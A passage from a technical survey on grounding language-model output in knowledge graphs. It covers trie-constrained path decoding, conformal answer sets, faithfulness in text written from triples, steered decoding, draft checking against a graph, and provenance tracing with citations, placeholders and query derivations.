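The questions and expected answers stayed the same, so each system's score could be compared with its own score on the full graph. The study tested neural networks trained for the task, systems that put the graph in a prompt, agents such as Think-on-Graph, and plain language models.

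Removing triples near the answer lowered scores the most. Removing triples near the question's entity often made no difference and sometimes improved scores. This may be because many of those triples were distracting, or because a model with the remaining triples in its prompt can still recognise the answer without the link to the question.

The second explanation would not apply to GCR's path writer, which Wang and colleagues did not test. If the first triple of a path is missing, GCR's search can't get past the gap, so the trie leaves out everything beyond it unless another route leads there. GCR may be more vulnerable to gaps near the question than these results suggest.

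Some systems fill gaps in the graph by adding triples taken from text or from a language model. A constrained path can then be in the graph because a model put it there. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) evaluates such additions on versions of WebQSP and CWQ with needed triples deleted at rates of 20% and 40%. It scores separately whether an added triple matches a deleted one and whether a source passage supports it. Separate scores are useful because a model can restore a true fact from memory without having a passage to cite for it.

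### Masking is not the same as conditioning

The problem so far has been what the trie contains, but the mask also affects which of the permitted paths the model writes.

One might expect a constrained model to behave like the original model with its invalid outputs thrown away. In other words, the probability of each path would be

$$P(w \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{P(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \in W]}{\sum_{w' \in W} P(w')}$$

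where $\mathbf{1}[w \in W]$ is one if the path is in the trie and zero otherwise. This is conditioning on validity. Masking one token at a time, with rescaling, gives something else:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(w) = \frac{P(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \in W]}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

The denominator is the same for every valid path in the first formula, but in the second it depends on the path and is smallest where the mask removed the most probability. Masking therefore favours paths that the model was unlikely to complete on its own.

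For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model would write a valid continuation only 1% of the time. After B, every continuation is valid. The mask permits both tokens because both can begin a valid path, so the decoder picks A 90% of the time and then has to finish with an unlikely continuation. If we condition on validity instead, A has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B has a weight of 0.1, so the probability of A is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%.

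| Output | No constraint | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, valid | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Starts with B, valid | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Park, Wang and colleagues described this problem early on in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), for constraints written as a grammar. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write four more zeros. Only 30% of its strings now ended in 1.

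To condition exactly on the text being valid, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid text. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. Masking sets it to 1 whenever it is above zero. Their method, ASAp, starts with these estimates and lowers them as it collects samples. It converges on the exact probabilities, but, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

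Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to predict the missing factor from information the masking software already has. Averaged across their grammars, the output was four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than with masking alone, as measured by KL divergence. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

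GCR probably suffers less from this distortion than a system that samples one token at a time. Its formula does not rescale, so a complete path's score is $P(w)$, and the valid paths rank in the same order as they do under conditioning. The ranking can still go wrong if the decoder drops a path before it is complete. If the decoder keeps only one unfinished path, it keeps A and loses B. If it keeps two, and A and B each lead to one valid path, the final scores are 0.009 and 0.1, and B ranks first. *GrammarRL* (2026) likewise lists beam search among the strategies for narrowing the gap. GCR keeps ten paths, but it can still drop a good one early when an entity has many relations.

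A trie also makes exact conditioning easier. A two-hop trie may hold only a few thousand paths, so a program could score all of them, whereas a grammar can allow too many texts for a program to sum their probabilities.

Conditioning may not improve the answers. Suppose the question is where someone was born, A is "place of birth", and B is "school". After "place of birth", the model gives 99% to a city that the graph does not list and 1% to the one it does. As in the table, masking then produces the birthplace path 90% of the time and conditioning produces it 8% of the time, because the model's memory differs from the graph. Conditioning preserves the model's preferences, including its mistakes. If the graph is the better source, it may be better to let the model choose the relation and take the city from the graph.

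### When a constraint helps or harms

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proves that masking an answer can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the correct answer satisfies the constraint and that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Under these conditions, the probability of the correct answer with the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the $Z_t$ along it. Each $Z_t$ is at most one, so the probability rises if the mask removes anything along the way and otherwise stays the same.

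The proof does not apply to the fall from 90% to 30%, because most of the strings that satisfied Mixtral's prompt did not satisfy the grammar, so the constraint excluded correct answers. The table also shows how both findings can hold, since if B is right, masking leaves its probability at 10%, which is no worse than having no constraint but much worse than conditioning.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on arithmetic, competition mathematics and joining the last letters of several names. Limiting the answer to a plausible form, such as exactly four letters for four names, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on the competition problems by 6.6%.

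None of these tests used a knowledge graph. The proof doesn't cover GCR's answers because it holds the reasoning fixed and constrains the answer, whereas GCR constrains the reasoning and leaves the answer free. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constraining the reasoning has an indeterminate effect when the constraint keeps some good reasoning and excludes some. If it excludes all the good reasoning and the correct answer, accuracy is zero. GCR never excludes the correct answer, so it can still be right after a useless path, but the path it shows is then poor evidence for the answer.

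### A guarantee about answers

Conformal Path Reasoning offers a different guarantee, one that covers the answers. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, start with a neural network that scores paths, with lower scores for more promising ones. They then use calibration questions, whose answers they know, to decide how many paths to keep:

1. For each calibration question, retrieve candidate paths and score them.
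2. Record the lowest score among the paths that end at a correct answer. If there is no such path, record infinity.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and set a threshold $\tau$ so that a share $1-\alpha$ of the recorded scores are at or below it.
4. For a new question, keep every retrieved path with a score of $\tau$ or less, and return the entities at the ends of those paths.

If $A$ is the set of returned entities and $Y$ is the set of correct answers, the theorem states that

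$$P(A \cap Y \neq \varnothing) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

so the returned set contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-\alpha$ or more. No language model rewrites the answer afterwards, so the guarantee applies to what the user receives.

The theorem assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The assumption holds if the questions are drawn independently from the same source. It may fail if a company calibrates on simple questions and its customers ask harder ones.

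Lin and colleagues calibrate on whole questions to avoid a problem with an earlier method, UaG, which calibrated hop by hop. UaG chooses which entities to keep at one hop using a threshold computed from all the calibration questions. Those entities determine which ones it can reach at the next hop, so the later scores are no longer exchangeable. To illustrate how errors carry forward, Lin and colleagues ask where the director of *Inception* studied. If the first hop drops Christopher Nolan, no threshold at the second hop can recover University College London.

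These are their results on the two Freebase test sets:

| Error rate allowed | WebQSP: sets with a correct answer | WebQSP: average answers returned | CWQ: sets with a correct answer | CWQ: average answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76.8% | 17.77 | 76.6% | 23.98 |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 7.14 | 58.8% | 11.40 |
| 0.8 | 50.8% | 1.62 | 29.9% | 3.39 |

The sets met their targets, but the strongest guarantee tested was 70% (an error rate of 0.3), which required sets of about 18 candidate answers on WebQSP. GCR's Hit score on WebQSP, which also measures how often the output contains at least one correct answer, was 92.6, with no statistical guarantee. Part of GCR's lead may come from the parametric knowledge of its two language models.

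Lin and colleagues count a path as correct if it ends at a labelled answer, regardless of which relations it follows. The path from Ferguson through his son to Hirsi Ali would therefore count. If a label is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer.

Missing facts limit this method as well. If more than a share $\alpha$ of the calibration questions have no retrieved path to a correct answer, the threshold becomes infinite and the system keeps everything it retrieved. If the search can't reach the answer to a new question, the resulting set still omits it, so the true coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds. The inequality holds only if the threshold is finite.

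Unlike GCR's path writer, the method returns nothing when no path scores well enough. On PathQuestion-Large, a smaller test set, the answer sets averaged 0.95 answers at an error rate of 0.8, so some must have been empty. The graph may still contain the answer when the set is empty, because at that error rate the threshold is strict enough to reject many correct paths too.

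## How closely does free prose follow a graph that is supplied but not enforced?

A trie works for paths because GCR always writes a given path the same way, but ordinary English can express the same triple in many ways. The triple (A Severed Wasp, author, Madeleine L'Engle) can become "Madeleine L'Engle wrote *A Severed Wasp*" or "*A Severed Wasp* is a novel by Madeleine L'Engle", and a paragraph that combines five triples has too many possible wordings to list. Systems that write prose therefore use weaker methods. They can give the model the triples and ask it to write them up, steer its choice of words as it writes, or check the draft afterwards and have the model revise it.

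### Writing text from triples

A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, so a program first has to flatten the graph into one. The usual method is to write out the triples one after another, with a marker before each subject, relation and object. An entity that belongs to three triples then appears three times, and the model has to treat it as a single entity in the text it writes.

In WebNLG, the standard benchmark for this task, a model receives one to seven triples and must express them in a few sentences. The main errors are omitting a triple, adding a fact that the graph does not contain, and reversing a relation, as in "*A Severed Wasp* is the author of Madeleine L'Engle". Additions are easy to overlook. For example, "a novel by Madeleine L'Engle" adds that the book is a novel, which the triple does not state.

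*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models on the 2017 and 2020 versions of WebNLG and on DART, a larger dataset that includes WebNLG data and triples derived from tables. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues chose these datasets because the training texts closely match their graphs. In the TEKGEN dataset, the average text mentions 0.84 entities and 0.92 relations that its graph lacks, so a model trained on it would learn to add facts.

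Two of the six models, T5-large (an older and much smaller model) and the newer T5-Gemma 2, were fine-tuned for the task. The other four, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B, Granite 4.2 30B and Nemotron 3 Ultra, were general-purpose models given instructions and three worked examples. When the prompt was only "Generate text from graph", GPT-5 mini wrote that the footballer Abel Hernandez "is a club for the Uruguay national football team", and it sometimes mistook the markers for names. A longer prompt removed these errors. However, the longer prompt describes relations as undirected and asks the model to express them in the most natural way. This works for "author", where only one direction makes sense, but with a relation like "defeated" the model would have to guess who won.

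Two other language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, judged the outputs against the graph by answering three yes/no questions:

1. Does the graph support every fact in the text?
2. Does the text reproduce all names, values and numbers correctly?
3. Does it express all relations without reversing or contradicting them?

For coverage, the judges also went through the triples one by one and answered whether the text described each of them. These are the results on the 2017 version of WebNLG, with DeepSeek's figure before GLM's:

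| Model | Overlap with reference texts (BLEU) | Texts that failed at least one question | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (fine-tuned) | 58.6 | 17.5% / 12.1% | 95.6% / 96.5% |
| T5-Gemma 2 (fine-tuned) | 55.4 | 23.2% / 16.4% | 95.4% / 96.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.5 | 8.5% / 3.5% | 99.1% / 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.7 | 4.5% / 2.4% | 99.2% / 99.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 52.9 | 9.7% / 5.3% | 98.9% / 99.3% |
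| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 9.2% / 3.4% | 99.2% / 99.7% |

The fine-tuned models also scored lower than the prompted models on the other two datasets. On DeepSeek's average faithfulness score, which runs from zero to one, the fine-tuned models got 0.82 to 0.88 and the prompted models got 0.94 to 0.98. However, the three datasets share many triples, so they are not independent tests.

The models made more errors on larger graphs, especially the fine-tuned models. By DeepSeek's count, the share of T5-large's texts that failed a question rose from 8% on graphs of one or two triples to 26% on graphs of four or more, and the share that omitted a triple rose from 3% to 27%. Gemma 4's failure rate never exceeded 6% at any graph size. GPT-5 mini's reached 20% on graphs of six or seven triples, but there were only 45 such graphs. A report based on a hundred triples would probably contain more errors than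 these figures suggest.

### Why overlap with a reference text misleads

T5-large has the highest BLEU score in the table and the second-worst failure rate. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with the reference texts, so it penalises a correct sentence for being worded differently. For the triple (Austria, language, Austrian German), one reference is "In Austria, the language is Austrian German." GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which means much the same but got a low overlap score. A sentence that swaps subject and object can still score well, because "*A Severed Wasp* is the author of Madeleine L'Engle" contains the same words as the correct version. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the benchmark's typical phrasing, which raises its overlap without making it more accurate.

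Across the models' outputs, the scores based on reference texts correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.92, but they correlated with DeepSeek's faithfulness score at only 0.06 to 0.36.

### What the judge models miss

The judges also miss certain errors. One researcher checked the texts that T5-large and Nemotron wrote for the same 110 graphs, and a second settled the cases where the first disagreed with the judges. They found a faithfulness error in 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance.

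T5-large misspelled names, altered values and reversed relations, whereas all nine of Nemotron's faithfulness errors were plausible additions. T5-large omitted at least one triple in 11 texts, and Nemotron did so in one. The judges were good at finding omissions, contradictions and altered names, but they caught only one of the two models' twelve additions. DeepSeek flagged six of Nemotron's texts, but only one of those was among the nine with a real error.

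The prompted models' low failure rates are therefore good evidence that the models rarely contradict or omit a triple, but not that they add nothing. An addition may well be true, but a reader who assumes that the text came from the graph will find no triple to support it.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, also found that results depended on the judge. Nine open models wrote texts in four languages from triples about Czech and Slovak topics, some of them deliberately false. The judge Kimi K3 rated texts from false triples 0.049 points lower than texts from true ones on a five-point scale, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated them 0.177 points lower. Kimi also gave higher scores than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on true triples and 0.16 on false ones, so its bias was larger than the gap it measured.

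Model size made a much bigger difference. By Kimi's count, omitted facts, unsupported additions and reversed relations each appeared in less than 1% of texts from models with more than 100 billion parameters. The three smallest models omitted facts in 7% to 10% of texts and added unsupported ones in 4% to 13%. But even a capable model can override its input. Given a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is correct but was not in the graph.

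Another option is to take the language model out of the writing step. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), language-model agents write a rule-based program that turns triples into text. If the rule for "author" always puts the person first, the program will never reverse that relation, and an engineer can read the rule to confirm it. But a badly written rule produces the same mistake every time, and any relation the rules don't cover needs a new rule.

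### Steering the model while it writes

If a program cannot list every acceptable sentence, it can at least estimate whether the text so far agrees with its source. Choi, Fang and colleagues developed an influential early version of this, knowledge-constrained tree search, which they described in *KCTS* (2023). The mask in constrained decoding multiplies a token's probability by zero or one. KCTS builds on methods that use a classifier's estimate, which can be anything in between. In the simplest version, the decoder picks the token

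$$y_t^* = \arg\max_{y_t} \; P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; f(y_{\le t}, k)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $k$ is the supplied knowledge, and $f$ is the estimated probability that the finished text will be supported by $k$.

A classifier's score can make a false statement less likely, but it can't rule one out. Suppose the model has written "*A Severed Wasp* is the" and gives "author" a probability of 0.5 and "work" 0.3. The decoder multiplies each probability by the classifier's score for that word. If the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the products are 0.05 and 0.27, and the decoder writes "work". If the classifier mistakenly gives "author" 0.7 instead of 0.1, its product is 0.35, and the decoder wrongly writes "author".

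Choosing one token at a time can also lead into a dead end, where every continuation is bad. KCTS therefore looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. For each token it repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current text and follow the most promising branch of possible continuations to its end.
2. Extend that branch with the tokens that the language model ranks highest.
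3. Score the partial text with the classifier.
4. Pass the score back to every token along the branch.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(s)}$$

where $\bar{V}(s)$ is the average support score found so far beyond token $s$, $P(s)$ is the model's probability for it, $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N$ is the number of visits to the token before it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term sends the search towards likely tokens that it has rarely tried. After a fixed number of rounds, the decoder writes the token with the most visits.

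All this depends on a classifier that can judge unfinished sentences, which is awkward to train because a response with an invented fact near the end can still have a supported opening. One earlier method labelled every token of such a response as bad. Another cut responses at random points but kept the bad label, even if the cut had removed the error. Choi and colleagues instead label tokens as good until the first unsupported one, and label that token and all later ones as bad. They call this reward inflection point approximation. To get enough examples, they paired responses with the wrong source text, or cut a response short and had a language model complete it with settings that make invention more likely.

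Their experiments used passages of text rather than triples. On conversations based on Wikipedia, KCTS raised the groundedness score of Flan-T5 XL, a model with three billion parameters, from 75.7 to 91.8 out of 100. The simple weighted version with the same classifier reached 87.9. Guiding only the first five tokens gave a score of 85.9, which suggests that responses often go wrong at the start. As groundedness rose, the naturalness score fell from 71.7 to 62.3. Human evaluators, two of whom were among the researchers, also preferred KCTS to the unguided model, but they rated ChatGPT's unguided answers as better supported than those from KCTS (2.62 against 2.37 out of 3).

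KCTS is also slow. With $N$ search rounds, each token takes $N$ passes through the language model and another $N$ through the classifier.

### What followed KCTS

Later methods try to reduce this cost or avoid training a classifier. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) scores the partial response and uses a tree search only to replace suspect tokens. *Token-Guard*, by Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), has the model check itself. It gives each candidate token the score

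$$0.6\,\cos(h_t, \bar{h}_{<t}) + 0.4\,P(a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of the candidate token $a_t$, $\bar{h}_{<t}$ is the average representation of the tokens accepted so far, and $P(a_t)$ is the model's own probability for the candidate. It rejects tokens that score below 0.4, then scores longer segments, rewrites weak ones, and can end with "cannot answer".

With Llama 3.1 8B, Token-Guard raised the average F1 across seven sets of questions from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best competing method reached 34.7. However, its token score measures whether a word fits the preceding text and whether the model expects it, so a false birthplace that the model has memorised would pass. Later steps compare segments with the input by overall similarity of meaning, but a sentence with the wrong city is very similar to one with the right city.

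Context-aware decoding, one of the methods covered in Huang's review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), uses the source more directly. It computes each token's probability with and without the supplied text, and favours the tokens that gain most from having it:

$$s(w) = a \log p_{\text{with}}(w) - b \log p_{\text{without}}(w)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the effect. Huang points out that if the source contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that gains most, so the method can make a text more faithful to its source but less accurate. Once the model has named the wrong person, better token choices may only produce a fluent sentence about that person, so the decoder has to go back and change the name.

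*CORTEX* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find unsupported tokens, contrasting the model's internal states for the same words with and without the source documents. It outperformed the other detectors it was compared with on two test sets, but it can't be used with most closed models because it needs access to those internal states. *GRAD* (2025) does steer the decoder with a graph, but that graph records which tokens tend to follow which, so its links are evidence about wording and don't express facts as triples do.

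### Checking the draft against the graph

The third approach lets the model finish and then compares its statements with the graph. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, introduced a system called KGR, in which a language model carries out most of the work in five steps:

1. Split the draft into separate factual claims.
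2. Find the important entities in the claims and retrieve the triples around them.
3. Select the relevant triples.
4. Compare each claim with them and suggest a correction where they disagree.
5. Rewrite the draft.

ChatGPT was asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father and answered that Nicolas Chopin was born on June 17, 1771. Wikidata gives the date as April 15. A system that retrieves facts using only the question would look up Frédéric and might never reach the triple about his father's birth, because the question does not name Nicolas. KGR can find that triple because it also uses ChatGPT's draft answer, which names him.

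Some drafts need several rounds of correction. ChatGPT was asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died, and wrote that he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. In the first round, KGR changed Moscow to Rome but left the rest, because Moscow is the capital of that district. The corrected draft then implied that Rome was the district's capital, so a second round changed the region to Lazio.

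Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three test sets. With ChatGPT, its F1 was 60.7 on simple questions, 60.8 on the more complex Mintaka set and 39.2 on HotpotQA. Retrieving facts based on the question alone, before answering, gave 60.2, 54.6 and 38.1. Only the Mintaka difference is larger than the two points that one question is worth in a sample of 50, and ChatGPT reached 59.3 on that set by reasoning step by step without the graph. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gained more from KGR on both of the harder sets but did worse with it on simple questions.

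The position paper *Position* (2026) lists two later systems, Re-KGR and TrustfulLLM, that follow the same loop of extracting, checking and revising. *GraphLoom* (2026) also splits the draft into claims, but a separate classifier decides whether the retrieved triples and other evidence support each one. Its prompt then lets the model edit only the unsupported parts, which lowers the risk of damaging correct sentences.

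The clearest recent numbers come from *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), which checks the entities given as answers instead of prose. Its detector is a small neural network that passes information along the triples of the retrieved graph. The network's input marks which entities the question mentions and which the model proposed, and the network estimates whether each proposed answer is wrong. The system then sends the model a list of the suspect answers and prompts it to try again, up to five times.

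With Llama 4 Scout, this raised F1 from 59.5 to 72.5 on WebQSP, from 57.2 to 71.7 on CWQ, and from 53.1 to 67.2 on PUGG, a Polish test set based on Wikidata. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the detector was still flagging an answer after the last round for a substantial share of questions.

The model in this experiment could only name entities from the retrieved graph or decline to answer. On CWQ's test questions, 55.1% of its responses were wrong answers and 21.7% were correct. Checking whether the named entity was in the graph would not have caught any of the wrong answers, which is why a trained detector is useful.

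General-purpose models did worse than KG-Guard as checkers. On WebQSP, GPT-5 mini was right about 85.3% of the answers it flagged as wrong, but it found only 45.3% of the wrong answers. KG-Guard did better partly because it was trained on each test set's labels. Many of the WebQSP and CWQ labels are doubtful, so some of the answers it was trained to reject may have been right.

### Errors in extracting the facts

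A check is limited by how well it extracts facts from the draft. KGR's mistakes came mainly from finding entities and selecting triples. On Mintaka, it found 60% of the entities it needed, and only 45% of those it picked out were needed. It often selected common words such as "films", which brought in many useless triples. Combining it with two standard entity-finding tools raised the share of needed entities it found to 74%, but lowered the share of its selections that were needed to 30%.

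Current models extract triples more accurately. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a language model extracted 6,014 triples from source material for 100 research tasks, and 2.4% were faulty. Most of the faulty triples were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Of all the triples, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning of a relation, in one case by swapping cause and effect.

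Small error rates add up over a long text. If a draft contains 20 facts and each has an independent 2.4% chance of being extracted wrongly, the chance of at least one extraction error is about 38%. Such an error can make the system wrongly change a true sentence or miss a false one. For example, if the draft says that *A Severed Wasp* is the author of Madeleine L'Engle and the extractor puts the two in the right order, the lookup succeeds and the mistake stays in the text.

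### A missing fact is not a false one

Under the open-world assumption, a triple that is absent from the graph may still be true. But according to the survey *SoK* (2026), fact-checking methods that score a claim by looking for a supporting path routinely treat a missing path as evidence that the claim is false.

In the worked example, the small graph about JaMarcus Russell lists his birthplace as Mobile and one team he played for, the Oakland Raiders. If a draft says he was born in Tampa, it contradicts the graph, because a person has only one birthplace. Naming a second team would not contradict the graph, because players change teams. A program needs to know which relations allow several values before it can call a mismatch an error.

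A checker therefore needs at least three verdicts. The judge prompt in *Beyond Questions* (2026) offers "entailed", "contradicted" and "cannot be determined", and requires the last when the evidence conflicts. *FactCorrector* (2026) instructs the model to delete undetermined claims. Deleting them suits a medical summary, where an unsupported claim could do harm, but it also removes true statements, and with a sparse graph it could remove most of the text. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) searches the web when the graph does not cover a claim, which keeps more of the text but brings in sources that may be less reliable. A third option is to keep the claim and mark it as unverified.

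### How the three methods compare

| Method | What it guarantees | What it makes more likely | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the triples | Nothing about the text | Large recent models state nearly every triple and rarely reverse one | One generation per text, plus training if the model is fine-tuned |
| Steering the decoder | Nothing about the text, because the score can be wrong | Wording that the score treats as supported | Extra computation as the model writes, up to many passes per token in KCTS; access to token probabilities |
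| Checking and revising | The lookup is right about whether an extracted triple is in the graph | Correction of statements that the graph contradicts | Several model calls per round, though it also works with closed models |

Steering and checking do little about omissions. Both test only whether the text's claims are supported, so a text that leaves out half the graph can pass. Human evaluators rated KCTS's news summaries slightly better supported than ChatGPT's (2.97 against 2.93 out of 3) but much less complete (2.40 against 2.88). To find omissions, a program has to look for each triple in the text, as in the coverage question in Priyanka and colleagues' study.

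*Semantic-KG* (2025) has a language model turn a small graph into a statement, extracts triples from that statement, and accepts it only if they match the original triples exactly. This should catch omissions, additions and reversals, provided that the extraction is accurate. The check suits the construction of a test set, where rejecting a good statement does little harm. A system that used it when answering users would reject many good drafts because of extraction errors, and the guarantee would still apply only to the extracted triples, not to the sentences that users read.

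## How can a statement be traced back to the triples behind it?

A checker such as KGR looks for triples after the model has written its draft, so those triples may not have influenced the draft. Other systems produce a trace (a link from a piece of text to particular triples) while answering. The model can write the citation itself, write a placeholder that a program fills in, write a query that a database answers, or look up each fact mid-sentence. These methods differ in how much of the trace comes from software, which always copies correctly, and how much depends on the model's choices.

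### Citations that the model writes

The simplest method is to put the triples in the prompt and tell the model to cite them. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a task called KaLMA, short for knowledge-aware language model attribution. The system receives a question and a graph, and writes an answer in which each sentence cites zero or more triples. In the paper's example, the model writes that the painter Artemisia Gentileschi was born on July 8, 1596, in Rome. It cites a triple for Rome, but the graph has no birth date, so the model writes [NA] after the date to show that the claim needs checking and that the graph can't be used to check it.

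The test set, BioKaLMA, has 1,085 entries about people in Wikidata. Each has a "minimum knowledge set", the smallest set of triples needed for the answer, averaging 6.8 triples. The baseline system retrieves the triples around each person named in the question and adds to the prompt one worked example that includes some [NA] marks.

A program can look up each cited triple and reject any that the graph does not contain. The 2023 version of GPT-4 copied 97.6% of its citations exactly, and LLaMA 7B, a small open model, copied 70.2% exactly. But the model still decides what the sentence states and which triple to attach to it. It can write "Rome" from memory and then find a triple that agrees, which is called post-rationalisation.

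The [NA] mark was less successful. Li, Cao and colleagues removed one, two and then three needed triples from the graph, and sentences marked [NA] covered only about 15% of the missing facts. This figure may understate how well the mark worked, because a model also scored zero for a missing fact that it sensibly left out of its answer. Still, readers can't assume that the graph covers a sentence without the mark.

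### Placeholders that a program fills in

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that gives the model data as named fields in the prompt. Wherever a value should go, the model writes the field's name in double curly brackets instead of the value. For example, it would write "JaMarcus Russell was born in {{PLACE_OF_BIRTH}}". A program then replaces the field name with "Mobile" and links the word to the field, so a reader can hover over it to see where it came from.

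The program copies each filled-in value exactly from the data, so the data determines that word, whatever the model remembers about Russell. If someone changes Mobile to Tampa in the data and runs the program again, the sentence changes to Tampa. This holds only where the model used a placeholder, and nothing stops it from writing "Mobile" as an ordinary word.

The model still picks the field and writes the words around it. If it wrote "Russell's favourite city is PLACE_OF_BIRTH", the field would link correctly to a real triple, but that triple would not support the sentence. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues list as a limitation that the references can be accurate while the surrounding text is wrong.

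The models nearly always picked the right field. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. They compared this with a simple program that searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every match. Only 35% to 46% of its links were correct, because a table of basketball statistics contains the same number many times. A "30" in the text might match one player's points and another's minutes. Recording the source of a value during writing is therefore much easier than recovering it afterwards by matching strings.

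GPT-4 could also work in two stages, first writing an ordinary summary and then rewriting it with placeholders. This resembles post-rationalisation in that the model chooses the references after making its statements, but the program then replaces each drafted value with the one in the data. This corrects any wrong number in the draft, as long as the model chose the right field.

For a harder test, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of 167 famous scientists, some with altered facts. They measured how many of the supplied facts another run of the model could recover from each obituary. Without worked examples, SymGen scored 71.8% and ordinary writing scored 69.1%. With two examples, the scores were 78.6% and 79.3%. Copying values exactly did not help much here, partly because the SymGen obituaries seem to have left out slightly more facts.

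They also tested whether the links help people. Sixty participants checked basketball summaries, some of which contained a reference to the wrong field with a value close to the right one. With the links, participants took 20% less time but were no better at finding the errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which may not be a benefit without better accuracy.

### Queries that return their own derivation

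A database computes an answer by matching triples, so it can record which triples it matched. GraphRAGProv, a system from El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, applies this to questions about a collection of documents:

1. A language model extracts triples from each passage and quotes the words behind the subject, the relation and the object.
2. A program finds the quoted words in the passage and records their exact position. If it can't find them, it sends the model a request for a correction.
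3. A language model translates the question into a SPARQL query.
4. Another program rewrites the query so that the database returns each answer with a formula that shows how it was derived.
5. The user follows each triple in the formula back to the quoted words.

The formula is called how-provenance, an idea from database theory. Multiplication means that the query used two triples together, and addition means that it found alternative derivations. For example, suppose a graph contains these triples:

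- $t_1$ = (JaMarcus Russell, place of birth, Mobile)
- $t_2$ = (Mobile, state, Alabama)
- $t_3$ = (JaMarcus Russell, birth state, Alabama)

Suppose also that the query for Russell's state of birth accepts either route, from his birthplace to its state or directly through "birth state". The database returns Alabama with the formula

$$t_1 \cdot t_2 + t_3$$

The formula also predicts the effect of deleting triples. Replacing each deleted triple with 0 and each remaining one with 1 gives the number of derivations left. If that number is above zero, the query still returns Alabama.

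| Deleted | $t_1 \cdot t_2 + t_3$ | Does the query return Alabama? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 · 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| $t_1$ | 0 · 1 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_3$ | 1 · 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 0 · 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| $t_1$ and $t_3$ | 0 · 1 + 0 = 0 | No |

With $t_1$ deleted, a language model might still answer "Alabama" from what it learned in training, but the database has no information about Russell beyond its triples, so its answer must come from $t_3$. Removing the answer requires deleting $t_3$ and at least one of the other two triples.

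This arithmetic works for queries that join facts or allow alternatives. It is not enough for a query that requires something to be absent, because deleting a triple can then create an answer. The formula also includes only the routes the query follows. If the query had followed only the birthplace, the formula would be $t_1 \cdot t_2$, even though $t_3$ is in the graph.

If two passages state the same fact, GraphRAGProv keeps two copies of it with separate identifiers, so the user can see both sources. In one case, the trace showed that one passage was enough to answer a question for which the test set listed two passages.

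The software guarantees that the formula matches the query it ran and that the quoted words are in the passage. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracts the triples and writes the query, and El Amrani and Galárraga give an example of each step going wrong. When asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from, the system correctly returned India, but the trace led to the word "Indian" in the source, which describes the film, not the director. When asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating, the system returned the correct year, 1986. The passages supported both triples in the derivation, but the query never checked that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game.

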